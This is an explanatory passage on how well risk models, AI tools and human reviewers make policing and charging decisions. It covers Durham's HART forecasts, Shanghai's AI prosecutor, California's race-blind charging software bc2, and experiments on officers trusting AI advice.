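HART was trained on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. It used 34 facts about each person and the arrest, mostly criminal history but also age, gender, postcode and the number of police intelligence reports. Its method, a random forest, combines many decision trees, each a branching series of questions. HART had 509 trees, each built from a random selection of cases and facts. Each tree predicted high risk (a serious offence, such as robbery or wounding, within two years), moderate risk (only lesser offences) or low risk (no offences). The most common prediction became HART's forecast. For one 24-year-old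 man, 414 trees predicted high risk, 87 moderate and 8 low. He was later convicted of murder, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a WIRED UK article.

Urwin ran the model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, which it had not learned from, and checked what happened over the next two years. For every 1,000 events, the results were roughly these:

| HART's forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed | Total |
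|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |
| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

HART's forecasts were right 62.8 per cent of the time. Forecasting moderate risk for everyone would have been right 48 per cent of the time, so the tool had some predictive value. People it rated high risk were nearly three times as likely as the average arrested person to have a serious offence recorded against them.

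Still, only a third of the high-risk forecasts were right. Press reports made the forecasts look much more accurate. *Risk formulas* (Rogers, 2018) repeats the claim that 98 per cent of low-risk forecasts and 88 per cent of high-risk ones were accurate. Urwin's tables show where those numbers probably came from. About 98 per cent of people rated low had no *serious* offence recorded in the next two years, and 88 per cent of those rated high had an offence *of some kind*. Measured against what HART actually forecast, the figures are 79 and 34 per cent.

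Durham police built the model to overestimate risk, because they most wanted to avoid rating a future serious offender as low risk. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, point out that this treats wrongly restricting a harmless person as the lesser harm. Durham called ratings that were too high "cautious errors". They were cautious from the public's point of view, but a suspect rated too high could lose the chance to avoid prosecution.

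The force's priority was also a poor fit for Checkpoint. People had to be rated moderate risk to enter the programme, and nearly one in ten people with that rating went on to have a serious offence recorded, about twice the share suggested by the data used to build the model. The force's most reassuring figure, a 2 per cent error rate, covered only people rated low risk.

A recorded offence didn't necessarily mean the person was guilty. Urwin describes three cases in which HART forecast low risk and the person then allegedly committed a serious offence. In two of them, police arrested the person over an alleged sexual offence but took no further action. In the third, a court acquitted the defendant. Urwin counts all three among the model's most dangerous errors, though all three forecasts may have been correct.

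### Officers, postcodes and the end of HART

During a live trial, custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent. There were three possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about a third of the time, and the campaign group Fair Trials isn't quite fair when it likens HART's score to flipping a coin in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. Still, HART's lead of 1.6 percentage points over the officers is small for such a complicated model.

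Thompson also reports that HART correctly identified 89.8 per cent of people who returned to custody for a serious offence, and that officers identified 81.2 per cent, but the officers' figure is very unlikely to measure this. In an early sample of 888 forecasts from the trial, Urwin found that officers chose high risk only 6 per cent of the time. If serious offending was about as common as in 2013, officers would have identified at most about half of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, even if every high-risk forecast had been right.

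In the same sample, HART's forecasts matched the officers' 56 per cent of the time, but both were moderate so often that they would have matched about 45 per cent of the time by chance. When HART forecast high risk, officers agreed in only about one case in ten. They may have been too reluctant to use the label, or they may have had information that HART lacked. HART used only Durham's own records, and *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one reason why it could advise officers but not replace them.

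The fiercest dispute was over HART's use of two postcode predictors. Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and the model's designer, Geoffrey Barnes, acknowledged that these could create a feedback loop. High-risk forecasts could draw more officers to an area, and the extra arrests could lead a later version of the model to rate the area as even riskier. The force planned to remove one of the two predictors.

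Durham had also bought data from Mosaic, an Experian product that sorted households into groups with names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". In the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, Urwin said that the force wanted to understand local communities and that custody sergeants made the final decision. Experian, a credit-reference company, said that it drew largely on surveys and public data and tried to avoid stereotypes. The privacy group Big Brother Watch (2019) had exposed the arrangement, and later found through freedom of information requests that Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the exposure. HART never used race as a predictor, but Kent and colleagues note that a complex model can pick up racial patterns from other facts.

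According to Thompson, Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the work needed to keep the model up to date and comply with ethical and legal oversight. Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues say it stopped in 2021. By then the force had used HART on about 12,200 people, and 3,292 of the assessments had been high risk. The force hasn't released figures on how many of those people it prosecuted.

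We can learn little from HART's accuracy about whether software could decide on charges. Under the Code for Crown Prosecutors, prosecutors can consider whether someone is likely to offend again, but only as part of one of several public interest questions. In Leanne's case, the model would have used her record, age and postcode, but not the footage, her son or her remark to Colin.

### The "AI prosecutor" in Shanghai

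In December 2021 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had built a machine that could charge people with crimes. Given a verbal description of a case, it reportedly chose the charge with more than 97 per cent accuracy. It covered eight common crimes, including theft. The Shanghai Pudong People's Procuratorate, the country's largest district prosecution office, built and tested it. The lead scientist was Shi Yong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

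The newspaper's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, quotes a paper in the Chinese journal *Management Review* in which Shi and his colleagues wrote that the system could replace prosecutors in decision-making "to a certain extent". But there seems to be no public evidence that the machine ever charged a real suspect without a prosecutor's decision, or that anyone outside the project tested it.

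What the 97 per cent score means depends on the task. Science and Technology Daily (2022), a Chinese newspaper, wrote that the system could judge whether a person was guilty. If that was its task, the score would be worthless, because Chinese courts convict well over 99 per cent of defendants and a program that always answered "guilty" would score higher. If the machine instead chose which of eight offences best matched a description, 97 per cent was a respectable result for 2021. It would still be doing only the first part of the charging decision, and only after a person had written down what happened. In Leanne's case, a person who wrote "the suspect stole six items" would already have decided that she was dishonest.

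Chinese prosecutors have since moved on to language models. Shanghai Government Procurement's *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求* sets out the specification for a 2026 upgrade of the Shanghai system. It cites a 2025 national pilot plan for applications that assist prosecutors in handling, supervising and managing cases. It does not mention replacing prosecutors, the idea that made the earlier project famous.

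### Nobody has tested language models properly

There appears to be no good published test of how well current language models make charging decisions, even though American prosecutors may already be relying on their advice. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) lists charging recommendations among the everyday uses of AI in the United States and warns that prosecutors' offices lack the expertise to evaluate the tools.

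*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested three models on 928 home-security videos, asking separately whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Google's Gemini 1.0 never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police in 1,284 of its 2,784 answers. Those answers can be consistent, since a person might reasonably call about something suspicious. But recommending a charge after finding too little evidence would be a contradiction, because a case that fails on the evidence must stop, however strong the public interest. All three models are now long out of date, so the result doesn't show whether current ones would make this mistake, but it is worth testing.

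A proper test could use a few hundred closed files, including cases that prosecutors had declined to charge. The model and several experienced prosecutors would each decide every case independently, without knowing the outcome. If the model disagreed with the prosecutors no more often than they disagreed with each other, that would be good evidence of competence. The researchers could also plant faults, such as a confession that a court would exclude, and change details that shouldn't matter, such as Leanne's name. They would need to score each task separately, because a model that was excellent on the law of theft could still be erratic in judging the public interest.

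### Does a charge need a human author?

Some lawyers think even a perfect score on such a test would be irrelevant. *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, an American essay published in The New Atlantis in summer 2026, argues that AI output can't be an authoritative charging decision, however accurate it becomes. One co-author is a former prosecutor from the office in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that handled the essay's main example.

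In June 2021 someone fired shots from a car that a sheriff's deputy was following. News reports said that bullets had hit the deputy's car several times, but none had. The dashboard camera recorded the sound of gunfire but didn't show the suspect. The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder, but in New Mexico that requires proof of a deliberate intent to kill, which firing a gun doesn't establish by itself. The defence could have argued that the shots were warnings, or that a man who meant to kill from close range wouldn't have missed. The prosecutor instead chose aggravated assault on a peace officer, which carried a comparable sentence and didn't require proof of intent to kill, and the suspect was convicted.

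According to the essay, if you give Claude and ChatGPT the news report and ask each for a charging memorandum, one may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault. Each will also probably invent facts, such as nonexistent body camera footage. The essay doesn't report how often either happened, so this is more an illustration than an experiment. The test was also strange, because the report wrongly stated that bullets had hit the car, which makes an intent to kill look more likely. A prosecutor who had read only that report might also have chosen attempted murder.

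The essay's more basic objection would apply even if a language model made no errors. The prosecutor put her name to the charge, had to defend it in court and could explain how she reached it. The essay argues that a language model leaves no audit trail and that nobody answers for its conclusions. Better models would only make it easier to mistake a fluent document for real judgment.

A system could cite the statute and the evidence at every step. In Leanne's case, it would quote the definition of theft, link "dishonest" to the remark in Colin's statement and link "took" to a moment in the footage. Much of the complaint about audit trails would then no longer apply. A reader could check each step, and if the statute and the evidence supported it, it wouldn't matter much how the software came to write it. By the essay's own account, none of the prosecutor's reasoning appeared in the complaint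 or the indictment, so the machine's version might be easier to inspect than hers.

The citations help less with the public interest. The system could correctly cite the caution, the £19 and the hungry child, and then recommend either prosecution or a second caution. The citations prove that these factors exist, but not that one outweighs another. A human prosecutor's written reasons have the same weakness, though a supervisor can question her about them and hold her to her answer in the next case.

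The essay proposes four conditions for using AI in this work. Prosecutors must define the legal terms and rules it applies, the same facts must always produce the same result, people must be able to reconstruct how it reached that result, and the office must revise the rules as it learns from cases. Software that applies written rules to facts, like the kind Dutch police use for online fraud, could meet all four. That seems achievable for the elements of theft. But before using it to judge the public interest, the office would have to set how much weight a hungry child carries relative to a previous caution, which the Code deliberately leaves open.

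The remaining argument is about authority. A prosecutor's signature begins a case because the law gives her that power and makes her answerable for using it. A machine's memorandum cannot begin a case until a person adopts it, even if every line is right. But this depends on a country's law, which a legislature could change. The argument also doesn't show that a prosecutor is wrong to adopt a machine's draft after checking it thoroughly.

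### What prosecutors are told to do

Guidance written for prosecutors mostly takes the same view. The Justice Studies Center of the Americas, an inter-American body based in Chile, published a set of principles in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026). The principles state that AI tools "may never fully automate or replace decisions explicitly assigned to prosecutors by law", and give charging as one example. Under the principles, prosecutors' offices should also record a tool's input data, model version and recommendation, along with the human review and the final decision.

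Pizarro Zúñiga sorts uses by risk. Replacing the prosecutor in an important decision is prohibited. Tools that support the choice of charge, or guide a decision to dismiss or prosecute, are high risk. Summaries that prosecutors use to build their case are also high risk, so much of the software English police are developing for case files would be too. Scheduling and similar office work is low risk.

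He acknowledges that this scheme has a weakness. Many prosecutors in the region have so many cases that human supervision of AI is limited or impractical, and he asks whether supervision in name only protects anyone's rights. He also notes that support staff already make many decisions that the law assigns to prosecutors. In such an office, a rule reserving the decision to a prosecutor may protect a principle that the office had already abandoned before it started using AI.

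In the United States, *Hardwiring Justice* (Wallace, 2026), a guide from a company that trains justice professionals, allows AI to find patterns and inconsistencies but not to determine charges or recommend harsher ones by default. It also may not lead an office to drop cases without human review. Wallace writes that the prosecutor is accountable when the software is wrong. Some American offices already use software to hide clues to a suspect's race before a prosecutor reads the file.

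### Fines that start with a camera

Traffic enforcement is the one area where machines already trigger penalties in very large numbers. The Dutch authorities issue around eight million traffic fines a year, most of them for speeding and most based on camera evidence. In England and Wales, cameras detect nearly all of the roughly two million speeding offences that police record each year. The owner of the car gets a notice and has to say who was driving.

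Newer cameras are used to detect drivers holding phones. This takes more interpretation than measuring speed, so a person normally checks the picture before a fine is sent. In November 2023, a Dutch camera photographed Tim Hansen with his hand beside his head. A human reviewer also looked at the picture, and Hansen was fined €380 for using a phone. He said he was only scratching his head and that the picture showed no phone. Reviewers do reject some pictures, but the rejection rate includes only the mistakes they notice.

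Other faults don't show in the picture. In December 2025 National Highways, which runs England's motorways, admitted that cameras on some roads with variable speed limits had wrongly caught drivers about 2,650 times since 2021, because the cameras and roadside signs were slightly out of sync after a limit changed. That was a tiny fraction of all the cases, but someone reviewing a photograph would have seen a real car and number plate and had no reason to object.

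Speeding cases require little judgment, partly because the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the driver meant to speed. The penalty comes from a table, and a parent rushing a sick child to hospital gets the same notice as anyone else, but can object afterwards. In the Netherlands most of these fines are administrative penalties, so paying one doesn't leave a criminal record.

Leanne's case differs on each of these points. A camera over the till can record that she didn't scan six items, but not whether she was dishonest, and a conviction for theft could lose her a job. Parliament could still make her case more like speeding. Police in England and Wales have long been able to offer a fixed penalty for some low-value shop thefts, although an officer decides whether to do so. If a law turned every unscanned item into an automatic fine, a machine could issue it without understanding dishonesty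 or hunger. Leanne's son would then affect the outcome only if she knew she could object and did so in time.

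## How good are the human decisions that machines would replace?

One police officer might charge Leanne over £19 of food, while a colleague on the next shift might give her a second caution. Nobody would normally find out that they differed, because only one of them gets the case. To learn how much people's decisions vary, or how often they are wrong, researchers have to give the same file to many people or re-examine files someone else has handled.

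### Screening violence in the West Midlands

In 2012 and 2013 West Midlands Police, a large English force, screened violent crimes with a checklist based on officers' experience and intuition. In *Solving Violent Crime*, Olphin (2015) compared the checklist with a statistical formula. He built the formula on half of the force's 29,105 non-domestic violent crimes from that period and tested both methods on the other half.

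Most items on the checklist had no significant connection with whether police solved the case. Cases with the CCTV box ticked were less likely to be solved, apparently because officers ticked it when they only thought a camera might exist. Other items, such as media interest, had little to do with whether a case could be solved. Olphin kept several of these in his own method because closing cases with those features could damage the force's reputation.

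| | Force's checklist | Olphin's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cases marked for investigation | 13,256 | 10,625 |
| Cases marked for closure | 1,296 | 3,927 |
| Solved cases among those marked for closure | 0 | 470 |
| Share of all 14,552 cases classed correctly | 52.4% | 64.1% |

Olphin's measure of accuracy counts a wasted investigation and a missed case as equally bad, which matters because the two methods made different mistakes. The force kept 91 per cent of cases open, so all its visible errors were wasted investigations. The formula would have avoided 2,631 investigations but lost 470 detections, or one for every five or six investigations avoided. Kent's tool lost only about one detection for every 25 investigations avoided, though on minor assaults that police rarely solved anyway. A chief constable who thinks one solved violent crime is worth six extra investigations should prefer the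 force's checklist.

The checklist's record of zero errors is misleading. Police solved none of the 1,296 cases the force had closed, so every closure counted as correct, although Olphin acknowledges that some may have been solvable. The formula's closures could count as errors because most of the cases it would have closed had gone to an investigator, who sometimes solved them.

The comparison may also have favoured the formula, which used the number of witness statements and property forms on file. Officers may have added some of these after the screening decision. If so, the formula used information that the screeners lacked.

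### Files that should have gone back

Administrative staff at CPS triage check that a police file contains the required documents, without making any legal judgment. HMCPSI and HMICFRS examined 101 triaged files in a joint inspection published in July 2025. Staff had accepted 69.3 per cent at the first attempt, but the inspectors thought only 40.6 per cent met the standard. Staff had wrongly rejected 3 per cent of the files and wrongly accepted 31.7 per cent, which was more than half of the deficient files.

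Prosecutors made mistakes too. If a case needs more work, the prosecutor sends the police an action plan that lists what to do or obtain. The inspectors found that prosecutors had missed at least one necessary action in 70.7 per cent of cases and three or more in 40.6 per cent. When a second prosecutor took over a case, they often interpreted the facts differently and asked for new material. In Ryan's case, the first prosecutor might ask for the dentist's report, and weeks later the second might ask for a statement from everyone who paid by card that evening.

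Software that reliably flagged a missing dentist's report would probably improve on this. But the figures concern case preparation, and a prosecutor who forgets to ask for a document may still make the right charging decision. The inspectors' verdicts are also human judgments, and another team might have listed different actions as necessary.

### One man at a train station

The best evidence on charging decisions comes from the United States, where researchers gave hundreds of prosecutors the same invented case. In the case, a 29-year-old man called Johnson is begging for his fare at a train station, slightly drunk and upset because his girlfriend has left him. He shouts obscenities, grabs a woman's arm and holds a knife by his side. Nobody is hurt, he gives himself up, and he has no criminal record.

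*Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions* (Wright, Cain and Baughman, 2024) reports that the researchers emailed 4,484 state and local prosecutors and that 542, or 12 per cent, completed the survey. All of them received the same list of possible charges, range of penalties and police reports, except that Johnson's race and job varied between versions of the reports. One version mentioned neither. In the other four he was black or white, and an accountant or a fast-food worker.

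Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, analysed the answers of 467 prosecutors. They found no detectable effect of race or class on whether prosecutors charged a felony (the more serious class of American crime), or on the fine or jail term they wanted.

The prosecutors disagreed widely about what Johnson deserved. According to Inquest's *Cracking the Black Box*, an essay by the researchers, 3 per cent would not have charged him at all and 16 per cent chose a felony. At that rate, two prosecutors picked at random would disagree about whether to charge a felony more than a quarter of the time. More than 70 per cent wanted no jail time, but some recommended up to two years. Robertson, Wright and Baughman (2022), in *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion*, call this "wild heterogeneity".

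The researchers wrote the case to leave room for discretion, and prosecutors would presumably agree more often about a clear-cut robbery. Fewer than one in ten of the prosecutors worked in an office with mandatory charging guidelines, and almost three-quarters said that front-line prosecutors decided alone. English prosecutors all apply the same Code, which may make them more consistent, though they can still differ on the public interest.

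The result on race is reassuring but limited. If the five groups were about equal, some 187 prosecutors read about a black Johnson and 187 about a white one. With groups of that size, chance could produce a gap of about seven percentage points in felony charges, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of three or four. The prosecutors had also volunteered, and the defendant was fictional. In *Prosecutors' race, class bias may not drive criminal justice disparities* (2020), a University of Arizona press release, Robertson suggests that years of public scrutiny and training may have made prosecutors more careful. He still favours hiding defendants' race from them.

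### Real cases point both ways

Evidence of racial bias in American charging decisions is mixed. Rehavi and Starr (2015) followed federal cases from arrest to sentence and found that the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence were 1.75 times higher for black people than for comparable white people. Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer, and prosecutors' initial charging decisions explained most of that gap. *Stacking the Charges* (Clark, 2026) found that prosecutors in Cook County, which includes Chicago, added more secondary charges in cases with black defendants.

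Other studies found less racial bias. Sloan (2019) estimated that defendants with a prosecutor of the opposite race were 5 percentage points more likely to be convicted of a property crime, but found no such effect for other crimes. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) examined six years of charging decisions in a large American county. After adjusting for the alleged offence, arrest history and other facts, it found no significant difference in charging between black or Hispanic suspects and white ones. It also cites a few studies in which prosecutors seemed to favour minority suspects.

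Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between offices and types of crime, but some probably arises because the records are incomplete. Suppose two men face arrest for the same kind of assault, but the witness against one of them is far more convincing. A researcher who sees only the offence and the men's criminal records can mistake a sound decision to treat them differently for bias, or miss bias that is there. The train station experiment avoids this problem by keeping the evidence identical, but it uses an invented case. The research therefore doesn't provide a single rate of human bias that a machine would have to beat.

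### Hiding race from the prosecutor

California uses AI to limit bias in charging but leaves the decision to a person. Since January 2025, state law has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without being told the race of anyone involved. The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) set out the procedure.

1. *Redaction.* Software, or a member of staff who has no part in the charging decision, removes names, stated race or ethnicity, and skin colour from at least the narrative part of the police report.
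2. *First review.* A prosecutor who doesn't know the missing facts reads the redacted text and records whether the case should be charged, without choosing a particular offence. Photographs and video that could reveal anyone's race stay out of sight.
3. *Second review.* The same prosecutor reads the original report, looks at all the other evidence and makes the real decision in the usual way.
4. *Explanation.* If the answer has changed, the prosecutor records why. The office must disclose the change and the reason on request once the case is over, subject to some legal exceptions.

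Prosecutors can change their first decision. If the first decision helps, it is because they must justify changing it after they learn someone's race. Justifying a change may take little effort, because the guidelines let offices provide a list of standard reasons to choose from, such as a video that revealed a legal defence.

Offices may leave some crimes out of the blind review. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists homicide, domestic violence, sex crimes, hate crimes and physical confrontations captured on video, among others. A Californian prosecutor could handle Owen's case without blind review because of the shop's camera. Leanne's shoplifting would normally go through blind review, but the office might leave it out too if it treated her push at the door as a physical confrontation captured on video.

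### How the software removes race

In early 2025, 29 of California's 58 counties reported using bc2, free software that does the redaction. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), who all helped develop bc2, describe how it works and report their own tests of it.

The program first extracts the text of the police report, which may be a poor scan of handwritten pages. A language model, GPT-4.1, then finds the officer's narrative. In a separate step, the same model replaces names and racial clues with labels, keeping the same label for each person, such as "Victim 1", in every document. It has to distinguish the name Will from the verb, and a black man from a black jacket. The program then compares the new text with the original. If more than about a tenth of the characters have changed, the default limit, not counting the labels, it discards the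 result and tries again.

This last check would catch a model that rewrote the whole story, but not one that changed "came at me" to "approached". A small error like this does less harm here than in a drafted witness statement, because the prosecutor reads the original before making the final decision.

To test bc2, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. They measured how completely it redacted 1,067 longer narratives that had not already been censored for public release. After redaction, 3.3 per cent of these narratives still contained something that Californian law requires to be removed. The researchers used a more capable language model to find these leaks, and corrected for its errors by having people check a sample.

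Testing also improved the software. The first version of bc2 missed at least one of its targets in 30 per cent of narratives, partly because it didn't consistently recognise police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a black man. The current version misses at least one in 6.7 per cent of narratives. This is higher than the 3.3 per cent because bc2 aims to remove more than the law requires. Walia and colleagues used the same reports to find the faults and to measure the improvement, so they caution that the software may do somewhat worse on new ones.

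Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Their offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.7 per cent of the reports bc2 processed. The tests found a higher rate, so prosecutors may have overlooked some incomplete redactions or not bothered to report them.

### What the law leaves in

A report redacted exactly as the law requires would still contain clues to race. The state's example of redaction removes a suspect's complexion but leaves in his "long black hair". Addresses can be more revealing, because a local prosecutor knows who lives where. So bc2 also removes precise locations, hairstyles, hair colour and eye colour.

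Walia and colleagues measured the benefit with 1,445 reports. Given two reports from the same county, one about a white arrestee and one about somebody who isn't white, a statistical model can tell which is which 82 per cent of the time using every clue in the original reports. Random guessing would be right half the time. The model's accuracy falls to 70 per cent without the clues that the law requires to be removed, and to 63 per cent without those that bc2 removes.

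Prosecutors need to know some facts, such as the alleged offence, and the model scores 53 per cent from these alone. The law therefore leaves a gap of about 17 percentage points that further redaction could in principle close, and bc2 closes 43.1 per cent of it. These scores assume perfect redaction and depend on how a language model reads the clues. An experienced prosecutor could guess better or worse.

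### Does hiding race change the decision?

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested an earlier version of the software in the same large county where they had found no significant bias. Prosecutors carried out more than 400 blind reviews. They eventually charged 57 per cent of those cases, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers found no significant effect on charging. Because there was little or no bias to remove, the pilot could show that the procedure was practical, but not whether it would help in a biased office.

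The study did show how much prosecutors' views depended on evidence outside the police narrative. In the 416 cases with both decisions on record, they changed their minds in 144, or about one in three. They favoured charging in 68 per cent of cases at the first review, when they had only the narrative, and in 57 per cent at the second, when they had the full file. At first they may have expected the full file to be stronger than it was, or been harsher towards a person identified only by a label. A language model that gave charging advice from the police narrative alone would lack the evidence that changed their minds.

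A larger trial should give a better answer. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), a trial registration with the same title as the pilot study, describes a plan to randomly assign about 49,000 cases in five offices to ordinary or race-blind review. The trial needs that many cases because the bias may be small. The researchers assumed that prosecutors charged black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often than white people. If blinding removed nine-tenths of that gap, the trial would have about a four in five chance of detecting the reduction.

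The registry entry, last updated in December 2024, contains no results. In September 2026 Walia and colleagues wrote that the trial had recently finished but did not report its results. California has therefore put more than 100,000 cases through the procedure without published trial evidence that it makes charging fairer.

Race-blind charging could also do harm. In *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview published by Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial, Chohlas-Wood says his nightmare is a well-intentioned policy that makes things worse. Walia and colleagues describe one way this might happen. In a county where most suspects come from a disadvantaged group, a biased prosecutor might assume that every unnamed suspect belongs to it and treat them all equally badly.

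### Bias that arrives with the file

Redaction can't correct for bias in whom the police stopped and arrested or in how an officer described them. *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer 2023) begins with two men whom police in North Carolina arrested for breaking and entering in July 2017. Cody Helms was white and Darius Miles was black. Their records showed the same previous convictions, one for breaking and entering and two for possessing cocaine.

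But Miles's and Helms's records may not mean the same thing. If police had searched black men more often, Miles could have been convicted of drug offenses that would have gone undetected if Helms had committed them. A prosecutor who treats the two files alike would then carry the effect of those searches into the charging decision, even with the names removed. A charging model using the same files would have the same problem.

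Police may also bring weaker cases against black suspects. Jordan found that when Chicago police filed charges against black defendants, prosecutors were more likely to throw them out at an early review. This makes charging rates hard to interpret. Suppose police send prosecutors 100 cases against suspects of each race, and 60 of the cases against white suspects but only 45 of those against black suspects are strong enough to charge. A prosecutor who judged every case correctly would charge 60 white suspects and 45 black suspects. A prosecutor who charged 60 of each would look even-handed but would have charged at least 15 black suspects on weak cases.

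The California researchers' trial mainly measures the difference in charging rates between black or Hispanic people and everyone else. Random assignment can show whether blinding changes that difference, but researchers would also have to assess how strong the cases were to find out whether the decisions became fairer.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

Recorded outcomes are a poor way to judge either people or software, because they don't show which closed or dropped cases would have succeeded. A formula trained on them can score highly partly by copying officers' mistakes.

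A force can't know whether a case closed at screening would have been solved, but differences between supervisors offer a partial way round this. Suppose two supervisors are assigned violent crimes by rota, so that their cases are similar on average. The first keeps 80 of every 100 open, and detectives solve 12. The second keeps 50 open, and detectives solve 10, so the stricter screening loses about two detections per 100 cases. The force then uses a formula to pick 30 of the first supervisor's 80 open cases that it would have closed. Because detectives investigated all 80, the force can count how many of the 12 detections would have been lost. If only one would have been, the formula's selection was better than the second supervisor's. A real test would need thousands of cases and similar effort from the detectives on both sets, but the force wouldn't have to reopen any cases.

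Charging has no such shortcut, because a verdict doesn't settle whether the charging decision was right. Researchers could instead ask experienced reviewers to assess decisions by prosecutors and by software on the same files, without telling them which decisions were made by software. The reviewers could count the necessary enquiries that each had missed, as the inspectors did in England and Wales. Researchers could also give prosecutors the same files again after some months to see how often they decide differently.

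Such a test shouldn't give too much weight to consistency. Software that charged Johnson with a felony every time would be perfectly consistent, but 84 per cent of the prosecutors who read his case chose something less severe. Researchers also shouldn't combine every error into one score. Custody officers in Durham were almost as accurate overall as HART but used the high-risk label far less often. In the West Midlands, the better method depended on how many investigations a detection was worth, which the force should decide before it sees the results.

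The comparison should also reflect ordinary working conditions. An experienced prosecutor with an afternoon for each file is much harder to outperform than one with twenty files to finish by evening. The software should work from reports as tired officers write them, with missing documents and wrongly ticked boxes.

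## Do human checks catch the machine's mistakes?

When police forces and prosecutors use software in their decisions, the software usually makes a recommendation and a person approves or changes it. Everyone relies on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Kent's supervisors and Durham's custody officers both had this job.

Psychology offers two rival predictions about how people check a machine's recommendations. One is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which researchers have documented in aviation and health care. The other is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends closing Owen's case. A sergeant prone to automation bias closes it, even if he would have kept it open on his own. A sergeant prone to confirmation bias keeps it open if he already thought it worth investigating,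 but closes it if he thinks pub fights are a waste of time.

### Escape routes in the Netherlands

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested these predictions on 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) with a map of the area. A mock AI system predicted how the offenders would flee and recommended one of two places to cut them off. The officer then chose between the two.

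From earlier interviews, the researchers knew which place officers would probably prefer. Officers had told them, for instance, that cash machine robbers nearly always escape by motorway. The software recommended either the place near the motorway or the other one, at random, and either gave a short reason or gave none. This two-by-two design produced 294 observations. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, with these average results:

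| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.4 points more when it agreed with their own judgement. Explanations made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought, rather than trusting it blindly.

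The scores support a weaker version of that conclusion, since even unwelcome advice averaged nearly 5 out of 7. The article doesn't report how often officers followed each kind of advice, but its statistics imply that they followed about 58 per cent of recommendations overall. The software recommended the place officers were expected to prefer in 45 per cent of cases, so officers who ignored it and always chose that place would still have matched its advice that often. The implied rate is much closer to 45 per cent than to 100, but the software seems to have changed some officers' minds.

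Choosing where to intercept a car also differs greatly from deciding a charge. The officers had little to check the advice against, and neither place was the correct answer, so the experiment measured trust and couldn't count the mistakes that officers caught. A prosecutor with Ryan's file can compare a recommendation with the evidence, but she may examine the recommendation less closely if it matches her first impression.

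### Retired officers and members of the public

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025) reports a later Dutch experiment that did have right and wrong answers. The participants were 12 retired police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, they read investigation notes, chose a place to send a patrol, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. Some got an explanation in words, some got charts, some both and some neither.

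No type of explanation helped either group follow good advice and reject bad advice. Retired officers who got explanations in both words and charts reported more trust in the AI but did not make better decisions. The 12 officers were split into four groups, so that result is based on only about three people.

The AI was right in four of the eight rounds and the notes were right in five. On average, the retired officers chose correctly in four rounds and the other participants in three, so both groups would have done better by following the notes every time. But the researchers had assigned the right answers to fit their design, and participants may have had no way to work them out.

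The participants' comments are more informative. Half of the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's advice. Twelve of the members of the public said that they went with the AI when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking it was too much work. Both predictions may therefore be right about different people, since people tend to use professional judgement if they have it and otherwise have little choice but to defer. A new recruit is likely to be closer to the members of the public than to the retired officers.

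### Spain's domestic violence scores

Experiments can't reproduce the pressure of a real case, where a wrong answer may get someone killed. Spanish police have used VioGén in such cases since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer questions the woman, tries to check her account against other sources and fills in a form about matters such as threats, weapons and jealousy. The software then assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. At the lowest level she may get an occasional phone call, and at the highest she gets a permanent guard.

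The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. The four levels are low, medium, high and extreme. Officers can raise the level if they have noticed something the form doesn't cover, but they can't lower it.

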